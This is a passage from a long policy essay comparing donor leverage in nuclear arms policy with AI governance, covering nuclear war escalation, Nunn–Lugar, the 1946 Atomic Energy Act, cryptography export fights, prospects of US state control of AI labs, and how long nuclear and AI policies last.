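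The argument is that deaths in a nuclear war may rise much faster than the number of bombs used. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people, so 100 such bombs might kill 7 to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion. Yet a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which Founders Pledge cites, estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of roughly that size would kill 27 million people directly and could starve over 250 million more, as smoke cooled the climate and harvests failed. Such estimates are disputed, partly because many of the models assume that people don't adapt what they grow and eat. But even if the famine estimate is twice too high, the total would still be far more than 14 million. Stopping a small nuclear war from growing could therefore save more lives than preventing one that would have stayed small.

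Ruhl adds that prevention can fail through accident or misjudgement, and that nobody knows which measures work best because the world has so little experience of nuclear war. Since tractability is so hard to judge, he uses neglectedness as a guide. He searched a database of peace and security grants and found that right-of-boom projects received at most a thirtieth of philanthropic money for nuclear issues, even counting doubtful cases. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share was that high.

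Funders have had several reasons to avoid this work. Acton thinks people on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Foundation boards may not want to explain to the public why a peace programme is studying how to fight. Leaders may also find a war more acceptable if it looks survivable. Ruhl takes this moral hazard seriously and wants funders to pay for research on it, but he argues that accidental wars don't depend on such calculations and that civil defence could deter an attacker by making the effects of a strike less certain.

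Ruhl suggests that this neglect could make a grant for limiting a nuclear war after it starts ("right of boom") 30 times as effective as one for preventing it. That follows roughly if returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work are equally tractable. If limiting a war is only a tenth as tractable as preventing one, the grant would be about three times as effective. There is reason to think limiting a war is harder, because once it starts a few leaders make the decisions under extreme pressure, and outsiders can no longer reach them. Donors would have to do their work beforehand, by improving communication links or studying how limited wars end. Ruhl replies that nobody knows how tractable this is, which seems right, but that is a better argument for spending a modest amount to find out than for a factor of 30.

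The count also leaves out the government. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, does some work on what happens after the first use. Acton thinks this is a reason for outsiders to work on it too, because policy is easier to change on a subject officials already care about. Official interest may be limited, though. In a story Ruhl repeats, the strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute led the world in knowing how to end a nuclear war, because two junior staff had spent a couple of days on it.

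Even sympathetic funders have only partly accepted Ruhl's priorities. Longview welcomes proposals on escalation control and ending conflicts but lists them under "other areas", below the effects of new technology on deterrence and the competition that followed the end of New START.

### Openings and hindsight

Nunn–Lugar passed when a rival nuclear power was falling apart and its own experts were asking Congress for help. The deepest cuts in American forces came in the same period. Nothing quite like the years from 1989 to 1992 has happened since, so they are a poor guide to what a grant can do in an ordinary year.

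Longview replies that donors should prepare for openings because they can't predict them. The people behind Nunn–Lugar didn't predict theirs. After meeting Gorbachev in 1988, Hamburg and Nunn thought the Cold War might be over by about 2000. Carter's study was ready in November 1991 because foundations had been paying for such research when there was little immediate use for it. This is a strong argument for maintaining a body of experts. Whether to enlarge it depends on how often openings come, and one great success in three decades is too little evidence to tell.

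In a 2014 interview with Open Philanthropy, Robichaud credited philanthropy with an influential role in developing deterrence theory from the 1950s to the 1970s, in the opposition to the arms race in the 1980s, and in New START. Philanthropists also supported the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 to discuss disarmament. Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on the conferences for Coefficient Giving and found that philanthropists were their main backers and that the meetings probably contributed significantly to international cooperation and eventually to disarmament.

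These examples make it unlikely that outsiders matter only when an empire collapses. But they are weaker evidence of leverage than Nunn–Lugar, because none has a comparable account of which decision changed and what would have happened otherwise. It is also odd to count deterrence theory as a success for risk reduction, because experts still disagree about how much nuclear deterrence has contributed to peace.

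Hindsight is the more serious problem. Advocates chose these cases because they worked, and a multiplier of 50 for the best grant is weak evidence about the average one. Suppose foundations spent $30 million a year on nuclear issues for 30 years, or $900 million in total, and make the harsh assumption that Nunn–Lugar was their only success. With 10% of the credit for $5 billion, they would have redirected $500 million, or about 56 cents of public money per private dollar.

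Defenders of nuclear philanthropy compare it to venture investing, where a few successes make up for many failures. On this view, MacArthur's later $100 million programme, with its disappointing results, was one of the failures. Defenders can also say that a dollar spent on guarding loose warheads in 1992 was worth far more than an ordinary defence dollar, so even 56 cents might be a bargain. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the case depend on the value of the rare successes rather than the size of the multiplier. An assessment of AI governance should likewise count its failed grants alongside its best ones.

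A new donor to nuclear policy would find promising projects to fund. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, of which Longview is a founding member, received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It judged over $68 million of the proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million. Muehlhauser's team, by contrast, found too few good AI governance grants to make before 2021.

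## The case that the AI advantage is temporary

Someone can accept every premise in the case for AI and still expect its advantage to disappear within a few years. On this view, AI will come to matter so much for military strength and economic growth that no government will leave the main decisions to company managers. Governments will take over those decisions through binding oversight, contracts or ownership. The work will become secret because rivals will try to steal it. AI experts outside government will then be in roughly the same position as nuclear experts today, but without the contacts in Congress and the Pentagon that nuclear experts have spent decades building.

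Whether state control leads to secrecy depends on why the state takes over. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in June 2026 that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund. The fund would give ordinary Americans voting rights and seats on company boards, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also supports public ownership for democratic reasons. Outsiders might influence a company owned this way more easily than a private one. The argument that the AI advantage is temporary therefore depends on a takeover driven by national security, which is the kind most forecasters have in mind.

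### Forecasts of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project* (June 2024) that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. The essay is part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected rapid progress and a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, to make the mood in Washington somber around 2026 or 2027. He predicted that the leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

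Aschenbrenner thought the companies' relationship with the government would likely resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Defense Department, and that the government would not have to own them. He expected this mainly because he thought no startup could stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, but he also thought no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He called almost all other work on AI governance a sideshow compared with making the government project competent, and said hardly anyone was studying how to do that.

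Aschenbrenner's deadline is still at least a year away, and the change of mood came about when he expected. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout official rhetoric. A commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Anthropic supplied something like the frightening demonstration when it withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. But the companies haven't merged or moved to a secure site, and a June 2026 executive order only asked them to volunteer new models for government review. By Aschenbrenner's account, the original Manhattan Project also started slowly, with more than two years passing between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 and the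 full-scale effort to build a bomb.

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied to Aschenbrenner in *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024). They argued that the government would gain control gradually, using many policy levers as its security worries grew. It might start with reporting rules and security standards, then restrict customers or vet staff, and eventually buy shares. They thought full nationalisation unlikely because the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding, its largest companies were worth over $1 trillion each, and American policymakers generally preferred free markets.

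This forecast has fitted events better so far. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June order, judges that soft nationalisation is already happening and that outright seizure remains an option in a crisis. But the forecast was fairly easy to get right, because "soft nationalisation" covers everything from a reporting rule to de facto state ownership. One of Cheng and Katzke's reasons for it was policymakers' attachment to free markets, which was evidently weaker than it looked in 2024. By November 2026, the federal government had bought stakes in 40 companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

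A reader called Akash objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. One author replied that ownership and control differ, and that Washington might want control only over uses such as cyber operations and weapons. In that case, outsiders could keep their influence over commercial AI but lose it over the military and cyber uses where the danger may be greatest.

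A takeover could also happen without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might use it to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train frontier models. The courts might not allow this, but the idea isn't far-fetched. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defence secretary threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

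*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by the research group Forethought, challenges the idea that a single project is inevitable. One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Another argument is that national security will force the government to centralise the work, but defence contracts would let the government be closely involved with several companies. Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It would leave fewer independent people with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing.

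Several American companies still compete at the frontier, as Forethought thought they might. But it had also called centralisation plausible, so the past two years are only a weak test of its view. Forethought doubts that a single project is inevitable, but its *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from work in progress, comes closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It expects that if a private company builds AGI first, the company's government will step in and end up running a hastily set up project.

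### What the atomic scientists won and lost

The United States has already been through one such takeover, in nuclear technology. It began during the war, when the Army ran the Manhattan Project, and in 1945 the government had to decide who would be in charge in peacetime. On October 3, President Truman asked Congress to pass a bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The Army had helped draft it, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of nuclear materials, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful posts, and scientists who shared information could have gone to prison.

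May scheduled a single day of public hearings. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did the government's most senior science advisers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. Most of the resistance came from less famous scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

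Leó Szilárd, whose earlier appeals for secrecy had achieved little, went to Washington with colleagues to lobby Congress. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary, and won support from groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters. May agreed to a second day of hearings. Truman then withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that at first reflected the scientists' views. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, ten months after asking for the original bill.

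This was a remarkable success for a few months' work by people new to politics, but the scientists don't deserve all the credit. An adviser to Truman had also criticised the May–Johnson bill, and politicians wanted to hear from the scientists because they had just built the atomic bomb. A typical AI policy group has far less prestige. The closest equivalents to those scientists today are senior researchers at the frontier AI companies.

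The Act put five civilian commissioners in charge of making nuclear materials and weapons, with a military committee to liaise with the armed forces. But it also created a state monopoly, in which the government would own all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. TIME's *The Atomic Age*, a report from the height of the campaign, says that some scientists thought nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error. They lost that argument, and the campaign changed only which part of the state would be in control.

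The scientists did worse on secrecy. The National WWII Museum credits them with loosening the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which is fair when the final law is compared with the May–Johnson bill. But McMahon's first draft was much more open than the final law. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was working on McMahon's bill, and Congress tightened the section on information. The Act made almost everything about weapons design and fissile material secret unless the commission decided to release it, and ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, America's wartime partner.

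Civilian control lasted, at least formally. The National Nuclear Security Administration belongs to the Energy Department, which took over the commission's weapons work in the 1970s. The scientists' federation also survives, as the Federation of American Scientists. But civilian control did not restrain the American stockpile, which grew from about nine warheads in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the armed forces gradually took custody of the finished weapons. Many of the scientists had wanted international control, which never came. They won an institution that has lasted about 80 years, but it's hard to show that it made nuclear war less likely.

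In August 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to give private industry a larger part. Companies could now build and run nuclear reactors under licence, but weapons remained a government monopoly. Two months earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that scientists had fought for, had voted four to one against restoring the security clearance of Oppenheimer, its most famous adviser. The case against him rested largely on his past associations with communists, but the charges also mentioned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired the committee of scientists that advised the commission against a crash programme to build it.

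Oppenheimer's case shows that an adviser's influence is fragile when it depends on a clearance the government can withdraw. But the government still listened to other scientists, some of whom advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy on the test ban, which three nuclear powers signed in 1963. Outsiders with no clearance and no expert reputation had far less chance of being heard.

### The government's loss of control over cryptography

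Cryptography moved the other way, out of government control. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on serious research in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Three researchers at MIT soon produced a practical system based on the idea. British government mathematicians had made the same discoveries a few years earlier, but their employer kept the work secret until 1997.

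The US government tried to keep control of cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws, and a few years later the agency set up a voluntary system for reviewing papers before publication. The law still treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. When Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991 and it spread overseas, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case.

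In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government kept a copy of the keys. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the design, and hardly anyone bought the chip. Meanwhile, software companies complained that limits on exporting encryption cost them sales. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit funded largely by donations, backed a lawsuit in which a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code counts as protected speech. The government relaxed the export limits later that year and lifted most of what remained in 2000.

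Outsiders can therefore win against a security agency, even on a technology it considers vital. It took them more than twenty years, with help from an industry that wanted the same outcome. The NSA did not give up, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had worked to weaken encryption standards and to get data from technology companies.

But the winners in cryptography wanted the technology to spread, while many people who work on AI risk want governments or companies to restrain it. If AI follows the same path as cryptography did, the state will fail to take control, and people who want safety rules still may not gain influence. They may have to persuade a growing number of developers, some of them abroad or anonymous.

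### Which precedent fits AI

Private finance and general use make AI look more like cryptography. In 1945 the government already owned the nuclear plants and had paid for nearly all the research, so the Atomic Energy Act dispossessed few investors. A full takeover of AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies and their shareholders. As *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* observes, armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet private firms still supply most of these, and the government is only a customer, often not the largest.

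The cost of frontier AI makes it look more like nuclear technology than like Zimmermann's program, which anyone with a home computer could run. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that a government can find and inspect. A state could realistically control the few largest training projects while older and smaller models spread freely.

The compromise of 1954 is also harder to copy for AI because the same model has many uses. Congress could let companies run reactors and keep the bombs for the state because reactors and bombs are separate machines. But an AI model that can find security flaws for a bank to fix can also find them for an attacker. A government could still separate users by giving trusted organisations the full model and everyone else a restricted one. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was a step in that direction.

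The defence industry may be a closer match than either precedent. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing can sell civilian jets to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government. The Cairo Review likewise expects leading AI companies to remain privately owned while they take on classified work, security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. Under this partial takeover, campaigners could still press the companies about their consumer products, but they would know much less about the most capable systems and have fewer people to ask.

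Private actors may lose their advantage sooner because of their own warnings. The Cairo Review argues that the more AI leaders compare their technology to a weapon, the stronger they make the case for exceptional state authority over it. Campaigners who use the nuclear comparison to get politicians' attention strengthen that case too. Some of them would welcome that authority, because they think a government would be more careful than a company. Those who don't trust governments with AI have reason to worry, because their best argument for regulation also supports military control.

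### Act now or prepare for state control

A belief that the advantage is temporary can justify two opposite plans. One is to spend as much as possible now, while a few companies still make the decisions and will talk to outsiders. The other is to accept less influence now and build influence that would survive a government takeover, for instance by training people who could get security clearances or working out how to keep a government project accountable.

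An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a donor spends $1 million at the start of each of the next three years. In nuclear policy, each million buys a safeguard that reduces risk by one point a year. In AI, each million reduces risk by five points a year, but the state takes over at the end of the third year. Assume that the nuclear safeguards last and that the donor counts results over ten years.

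The three nuclear safeguards work for ten, nine and eight years, which at one point a year makes 27 points. If the AI safeguards survive the takeover, they work for just as long at five points a year, which makes 135 points. If the takeover undoes them, they work for three years, two years and one year, which makes 5 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 30 points. Suppose also that money spent preparing for state control achieves nothing before the takeover, but that each million then reduces AI risk by two points a year for the remaining seven years. Spending three million this way makes 3 × 2 × 7 = 42 points.

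| Plan | Points over ten years |
|---|---|
| Nuclear policy | 27 |
| AI now, gains survive the takeover | 135 |
| AI now, takeover undoes the gains | 30 |
| Preparing for state control of AI | 42 |

A fivefold advantage shrinks to almost nothing if the takeover undoes the early gains. Over twenty years instead of ten, the nuclear safeguards would earn 57 points, while the lost AI gains would still earn only 30. But a donor doesn't have to be confident that the gains will survive. If a share s of them survives, acting now earns 30 + 105s points, which is more than preparing earns once s is above about 11%.

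The example favors acting now in one respect, because it values a point of risk reduction equally in every year. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to begin around the time the government takes over. If there is little AI risk to reduce before then, only the later years count, and acting now is worth 105s. At least 26% of the gains would then have to survive for acting now to match nuclear policy, and at least 40% for it to match preparing. On the other hand, the example assumes that nuclear safeguards last, which the end of New START makes doubtful.

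So a donor needs to ask whether a government would keep each project's results. A company's promise may not last, but better ways to test models or protect them from theft would be useful to whoever was in charge. Forethought favours work that would help whether there is one AGI project or several, such as checks to stop an AI system from being secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Safety rules put into law now might also shape the takeover, since officials in a hurry tend to build on the rules they already have.

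The history of 1945 and 1946 complicates the advice to hurry. The atomic scientists had little success influencing policy before the takeover, and much more while Congress was deciding its terms. They were ready because they already understood the technology and knew one another. If AI follows a similar course, Longview's advice to prepare for openings applies to it too. A donor would then miss the best chance by spending everything before Congress acts, or by relying on experts who have never met anyone in Congress.

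## How settled policy is in each field

The argument that private actors have more leverage over AI policy assumes that officials in a young field have no doctrine to defend, so a good proposal can still shape the rules. This gives private actors an advantage only if undecided officials are easier to influence and if the gains last. American nuclear policy offers evidence on both points, because it was unsettled for most of the first twenty years after Hiroshima and parts of it have become unsettled again.

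### When nuclear doctrine was open

In the mid-1950s the United States threatened "massive retaliation", a huge nuclear strike in answer to Soviet aggression. Some civilian analysts doubted that enough American bombers would survive a surprise attack to carry out the threat. Many of these analysts worked at RAND, a research corporation that depended mainly on Air Force contracts. Albert Wohlstetter studied the vulnerability of bombers and missiles there, and his studies came to dominate RAND's work on strategy.

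Vulnerable weapons could push enemies into a war neither wanted. Suppose two enemies each keep 100 bombers at ten airfields. Twenty missiles, two for each airfield, might destroy nearly the whole enemy force, so in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first. If both put their weapons on submarines instead, a first strike gains little because the victim can still retaliate. Thomas Schelling, an economist who moved from RAND to Harvard, was among those who concluded that enemies could both gain from limits on their weapons, and that the United States should want Soviet forces to be hard to destroy too. Most senior officers found this reasoning odd. It also implied that missile defences could be dangerous, since a country with a good shield might hope to strike first and stop whatever came back.

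In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) calls these thinkers an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with recognised authority on a subject, shared beliefs about cause and effect, and a common policy aim. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to base their expectations on the experts' theories and models. The American government adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiations, and these ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences.

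Adler describes these experts as several factions with common ground against their rivals, and some scientists who preferred disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. If AI governance specialists can also agree on some intermediate steps, the disagreements over goals that Muehlhauser found among them may be less of an obstacle than they seem.

Private money helped get the ideas into government. With support from Harvard, MIT and the Ford Foundation, Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* and discussed draft chapters in a seminar in the autumn of 1960. Several seminar members soon joined the Kennedy administration, including McGeorge Bundy, who became national security adviser. According to the Weatherhead Center's *The Power of Restraint in the "Golden Age" of Arms Control*, Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration.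 The Harvard Crimson reported in 1970 that two other seminar members, Walt Rostow and Henry Rowen, prodded by Schelling's research centre, had persuaded the American negotiator in Geneva to propose the hot line between Washington and Moscow.

This is good evidence that outsiders can supply a doctrine when a government lacks one, but these were unusual outsiders. RAND's analysts worked for the Air Force, and Bundy was a Harvard dean. The government also chose which ideas to accept. In a doctoral study of RAND's influence between 1948 and 1963, Szalai argues that an idea is more persuasive the better it fits what its audience already believes.

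People without such connections could still contribute indirectly. Szilárd never belonged to RAND or held high office, but he was among the first to oppose missile defence, and his ideas reached people with influence. His record is therefore somewhat better than it looks from his failed appeals for secrecy alone.

The timing also suggests that a young field is not necessarily an open one. These ideas took hold about fifteen years after the first atomic bombs, following the Soviet launch of Sputnik and a change of president, whereas international control, proposed in the field's first year, had failed.

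### What two sympathetic presidents left alone

Parts of American nuclear doctrine were so settled by the time Barack Obama became president that he could not easily change them. In 2016 he considered adopting no first use, a promise that the United States would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. Supporters thought the promise would make an enemy less afraid of a surprise attack and so less inclined to launch early in a crisis. The secretaries of state, defence and energy all objected, partly because allies such as Japan relied on the threat of American nuclear use to deter non-nuclear attacks, and Obama kept the existing policy.

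Joe Biden had gone further before his election, writing in 2020 that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, his administration rejected both no first use and sole purpose for the time being but kept sole purpose as a distant goal. Both the 2022 review and the 2018 review under Donald Trump allowed for nuclear first use in extreme circumstances (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

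Neither president needed Congress or a treaty to make the change. The campaigners already had what donors usually hope for, a president who shared their view, and they still lost because allies and the president's own cabinet opposed the change. This was a particularly hard test because the promise concerned protecting allies. Presidents have had more freedom on narrower matters. For example, Obama's 2010 review called an old nuclear cruise missile redundant, and the Navy had retired it by 2013.

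Plans to replace the weapons themselves have been just as durable. Obama backed new submarines, bombers and land-based missiles while seeking Senate votes for New START, and Trump and Biden both kept the programmes going. In fiscal 2026 the new land-based missile is to get $5.3 billion, the bomber $10.1 billion and the submarine $9.6 billion (Liang and Flatoff 2026, *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*). The missile programme survived a 2024 review under a law meant to curb cost overruns.

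Besides funding the programmes, Congress has used its annual defence acts since fiscal 2017 to bar the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the act of December 2025 wrote this minimum into permanent law. Opponents could previously try to block its renewal each year, but now they need a majority to repeal it.

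### Nuclear doctrine in late 2026

Restraints on nuclear weapons have weakened, even as plans for new ones have become harder to change. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Before it expired in February 2026, President Putin offered to keep to its central limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. President Trump turned this down in favour of a deal that would include China. No negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

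The Association, which campaigns for arms control, is pessimistic about the dialogue that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced in November. It notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Its pessimism is reasonable, although a meeting of the three leaders gives officials a reason to ask for new proposals.

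Nuclear testing policy has also become less certain. In October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. Days later, the energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion, so it was unclear whether the policy had changed. The United States had not carried out an explosive test since 1992, but it had not ratified a treaty banning all nuclear tests, so the moratorium depended largely on each president's decision to continue it.

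The change in missile defence is clearer. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 but designed its homeland defences mainly to stop small attacks from countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, that would also defend against Russia and China. Schelling and his colleagues' objection to such shields shaped American policy for thirty years but no longer does.

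China's build-up makes another long-standing part of American doctrine, "damage limitation", harder to sustain. The doctrine requires enough weapons to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be launched, so the number needed grows with the number of targets. China has built at least 300 new missile silos. If American planners assigned two warheads to each, they would need 600 for the silos alone, a third of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States can deliver promptly. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

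In 2026 the Pentagon reviewed its nuclear strategy without preparing a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defence in charge, spoke in August of giving the president more limited nuclear options for a regional war. NBC News reported that he also wanted to put less emphasis on damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that dropping the damage limitation requirement would remove any good reason to enlarge the arsenal as China's grows. It also argues strongly against adding tactical weapons (shorter-range weapons for battlefield use), on the grounds that they would make nuclear war more likely. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon was postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once and was not abandoning damage limitation against either.

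Outsiders did influence this review. Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026) write in *Trump's Nuclear Review* that several of them had recommended a review. All five are former Pentagon officials, including Franklin Miller, who helped rewrite the guidance for the war plans in the 1980s. In a 2022 report, written while he was out of government, Colby had proposed planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese forces. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had written a complete draft posture review for whoever took office in 2025.

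People from think tanks still bring their ideas with them into government, much as they did in 1961. But much of the recent outside advice calls for more weapons or more ways to use them, and a donor who wants fewer weapons has to compete with it. Secrecy makes this harder. Colby said the public would not see the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The law does require the executive branch to give Congress a summary of changes to the president's guidance 60 days before they take effect. An expert whom congressional staff already trust could use those 60 days, but a newcomer probably couldn't.

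Nuclear policy in late 2026 is only partly settled. The policies of allowing first use and replacing old weapons look secure, but the size of the arsenal, the treatment of China and the purpose of missile defence are in dispute. The claim that outsiders face a fixed doctrine is out of date on those three points.

### The reversals of federal AI policy

American AI policy has changed faster. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, more than any model was known to have used at the time. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

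Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI and to review everything done under the old order. In May, just before companies had to comply, his Commerce Department abandoned a rule issued under Biden that January, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world.

The action plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, most of them to speed up AI development, build data centres and promote American technology abroad. Some of the safety work survived in a different form. Trump's officials had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gave it the job of testing frontier models for national security risks. The plan also called for research into how models work and how to control them. Officials had invited public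 comments and received more than 10,000, so outsiders could contribute, but so could companies and investors who wanted fewer rules.

Federal officials then turned to the states, some of which had passed their own laws, including California's on frontier AI. Trump's allies in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025, and Congress left it out of the defence act that December. In an order signed the same month, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states kept their laws while the legal fight began.

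By September 2026 Trump was signing a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. Within three years the federal government had required safety reports, dropped the requirement and then sought voluntary commitments. This supports the claim that AI policy is open, at least on safety rules. But Biden and Trump agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China, and a proposal that seems to threaten that lead may meet as much resistance as no first use did.

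### A revoked order and a revived missile

Policies that are easy to win may also be easily reversed. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and his successor could revoke it with a signature because Congress had never put its requirements into law. Biden also tried to cancel a nuclear weapon, the sea-launched cruise missile, but failed because Congress kept funding it.

In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines to replace the one that Obama had retired. Biden left it out of his spring 2022 budget request. His posture review called the missile unnecessary because the Navy already had a low-yield warhead on its submarines. Navy leaders worried that the missile would take up space and training time needed for conventional weapons, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it. By the end of 2022 Congress had provided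 $25 million for the missile and $20 million for its warhead.

These small sums kept the programme going until its supporters could do more. The defence act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to have the missile in operation by September 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). In 2025 Congress added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead, and that December it ordered a first limited deployment by 2032. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 included no new money, and the programme was still running on the earlier $2.4 billion. ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reports Senator Deb Fischer's complaint that the lack of new money could endanger the deadline.

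The missile's supporters had a budget line and members of Congress willing to defend it every year, while Biden's AI order had neither. But the example offers little comfort to people who want to reduce nuclear arsenals, because the victory for them was the cancellation, which lasted about nine months.

| Decision | How it was made | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nationwide missile defences | Treaty, 1972 | 30 years |
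| Removal of nuclear cruise missiles from ships and attack submarines | Presidential announcement, 1991 | Still in effect; new missile due by 2032 |
| New START limits | Treaty, in force from 2011 | 15 years |
| Cancellation of the new cruise missile | Budget proposal, 2022 | About 9 months |
| Safety reports from AI developers | Executive order, 2023 | Under 15 months |
| Worldwide limits on AI chip exports | Regulation, January 2025 | About 4 months |

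Multiplying the chance of winning a policy by the years it stays in force gives a way to weigh openness against durability. If a nuclear campaign has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of winning a treaty that lasts as long as New START, it can expect 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 years of policy. An AI campaign for an order that lasts 15 months would need a 36% chance to match that. So if AI policies typically last only that long, outsiders must be twelve times as likely to succeed in AI to get the same expected years of policy.

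Some policies may do far more good per year than others. If the most dangerous period for AI comes soon, a rule in force then could do a lot of good even if the next president scraps it. The AI examples also come from a single change of party in the White House, while the nuclear ones cover half a century. Congress could make AI rules last longer by passing them as laws, as it did for nuclear energy with the Atomic Energy Act.

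The legal form of a decision doesn't settle how long it lasts, though. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the old cruise missiles in 1991 without a treaty or a law, and his decision has outlasted both treaties in the table, partly because the Navy had its own reasons not to want the missiles back. The AI Safety Institute likewise survived the end of the order because the new administration wanted somebody to test models for threats to national security.

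## Whether outside pressure changes what companies do

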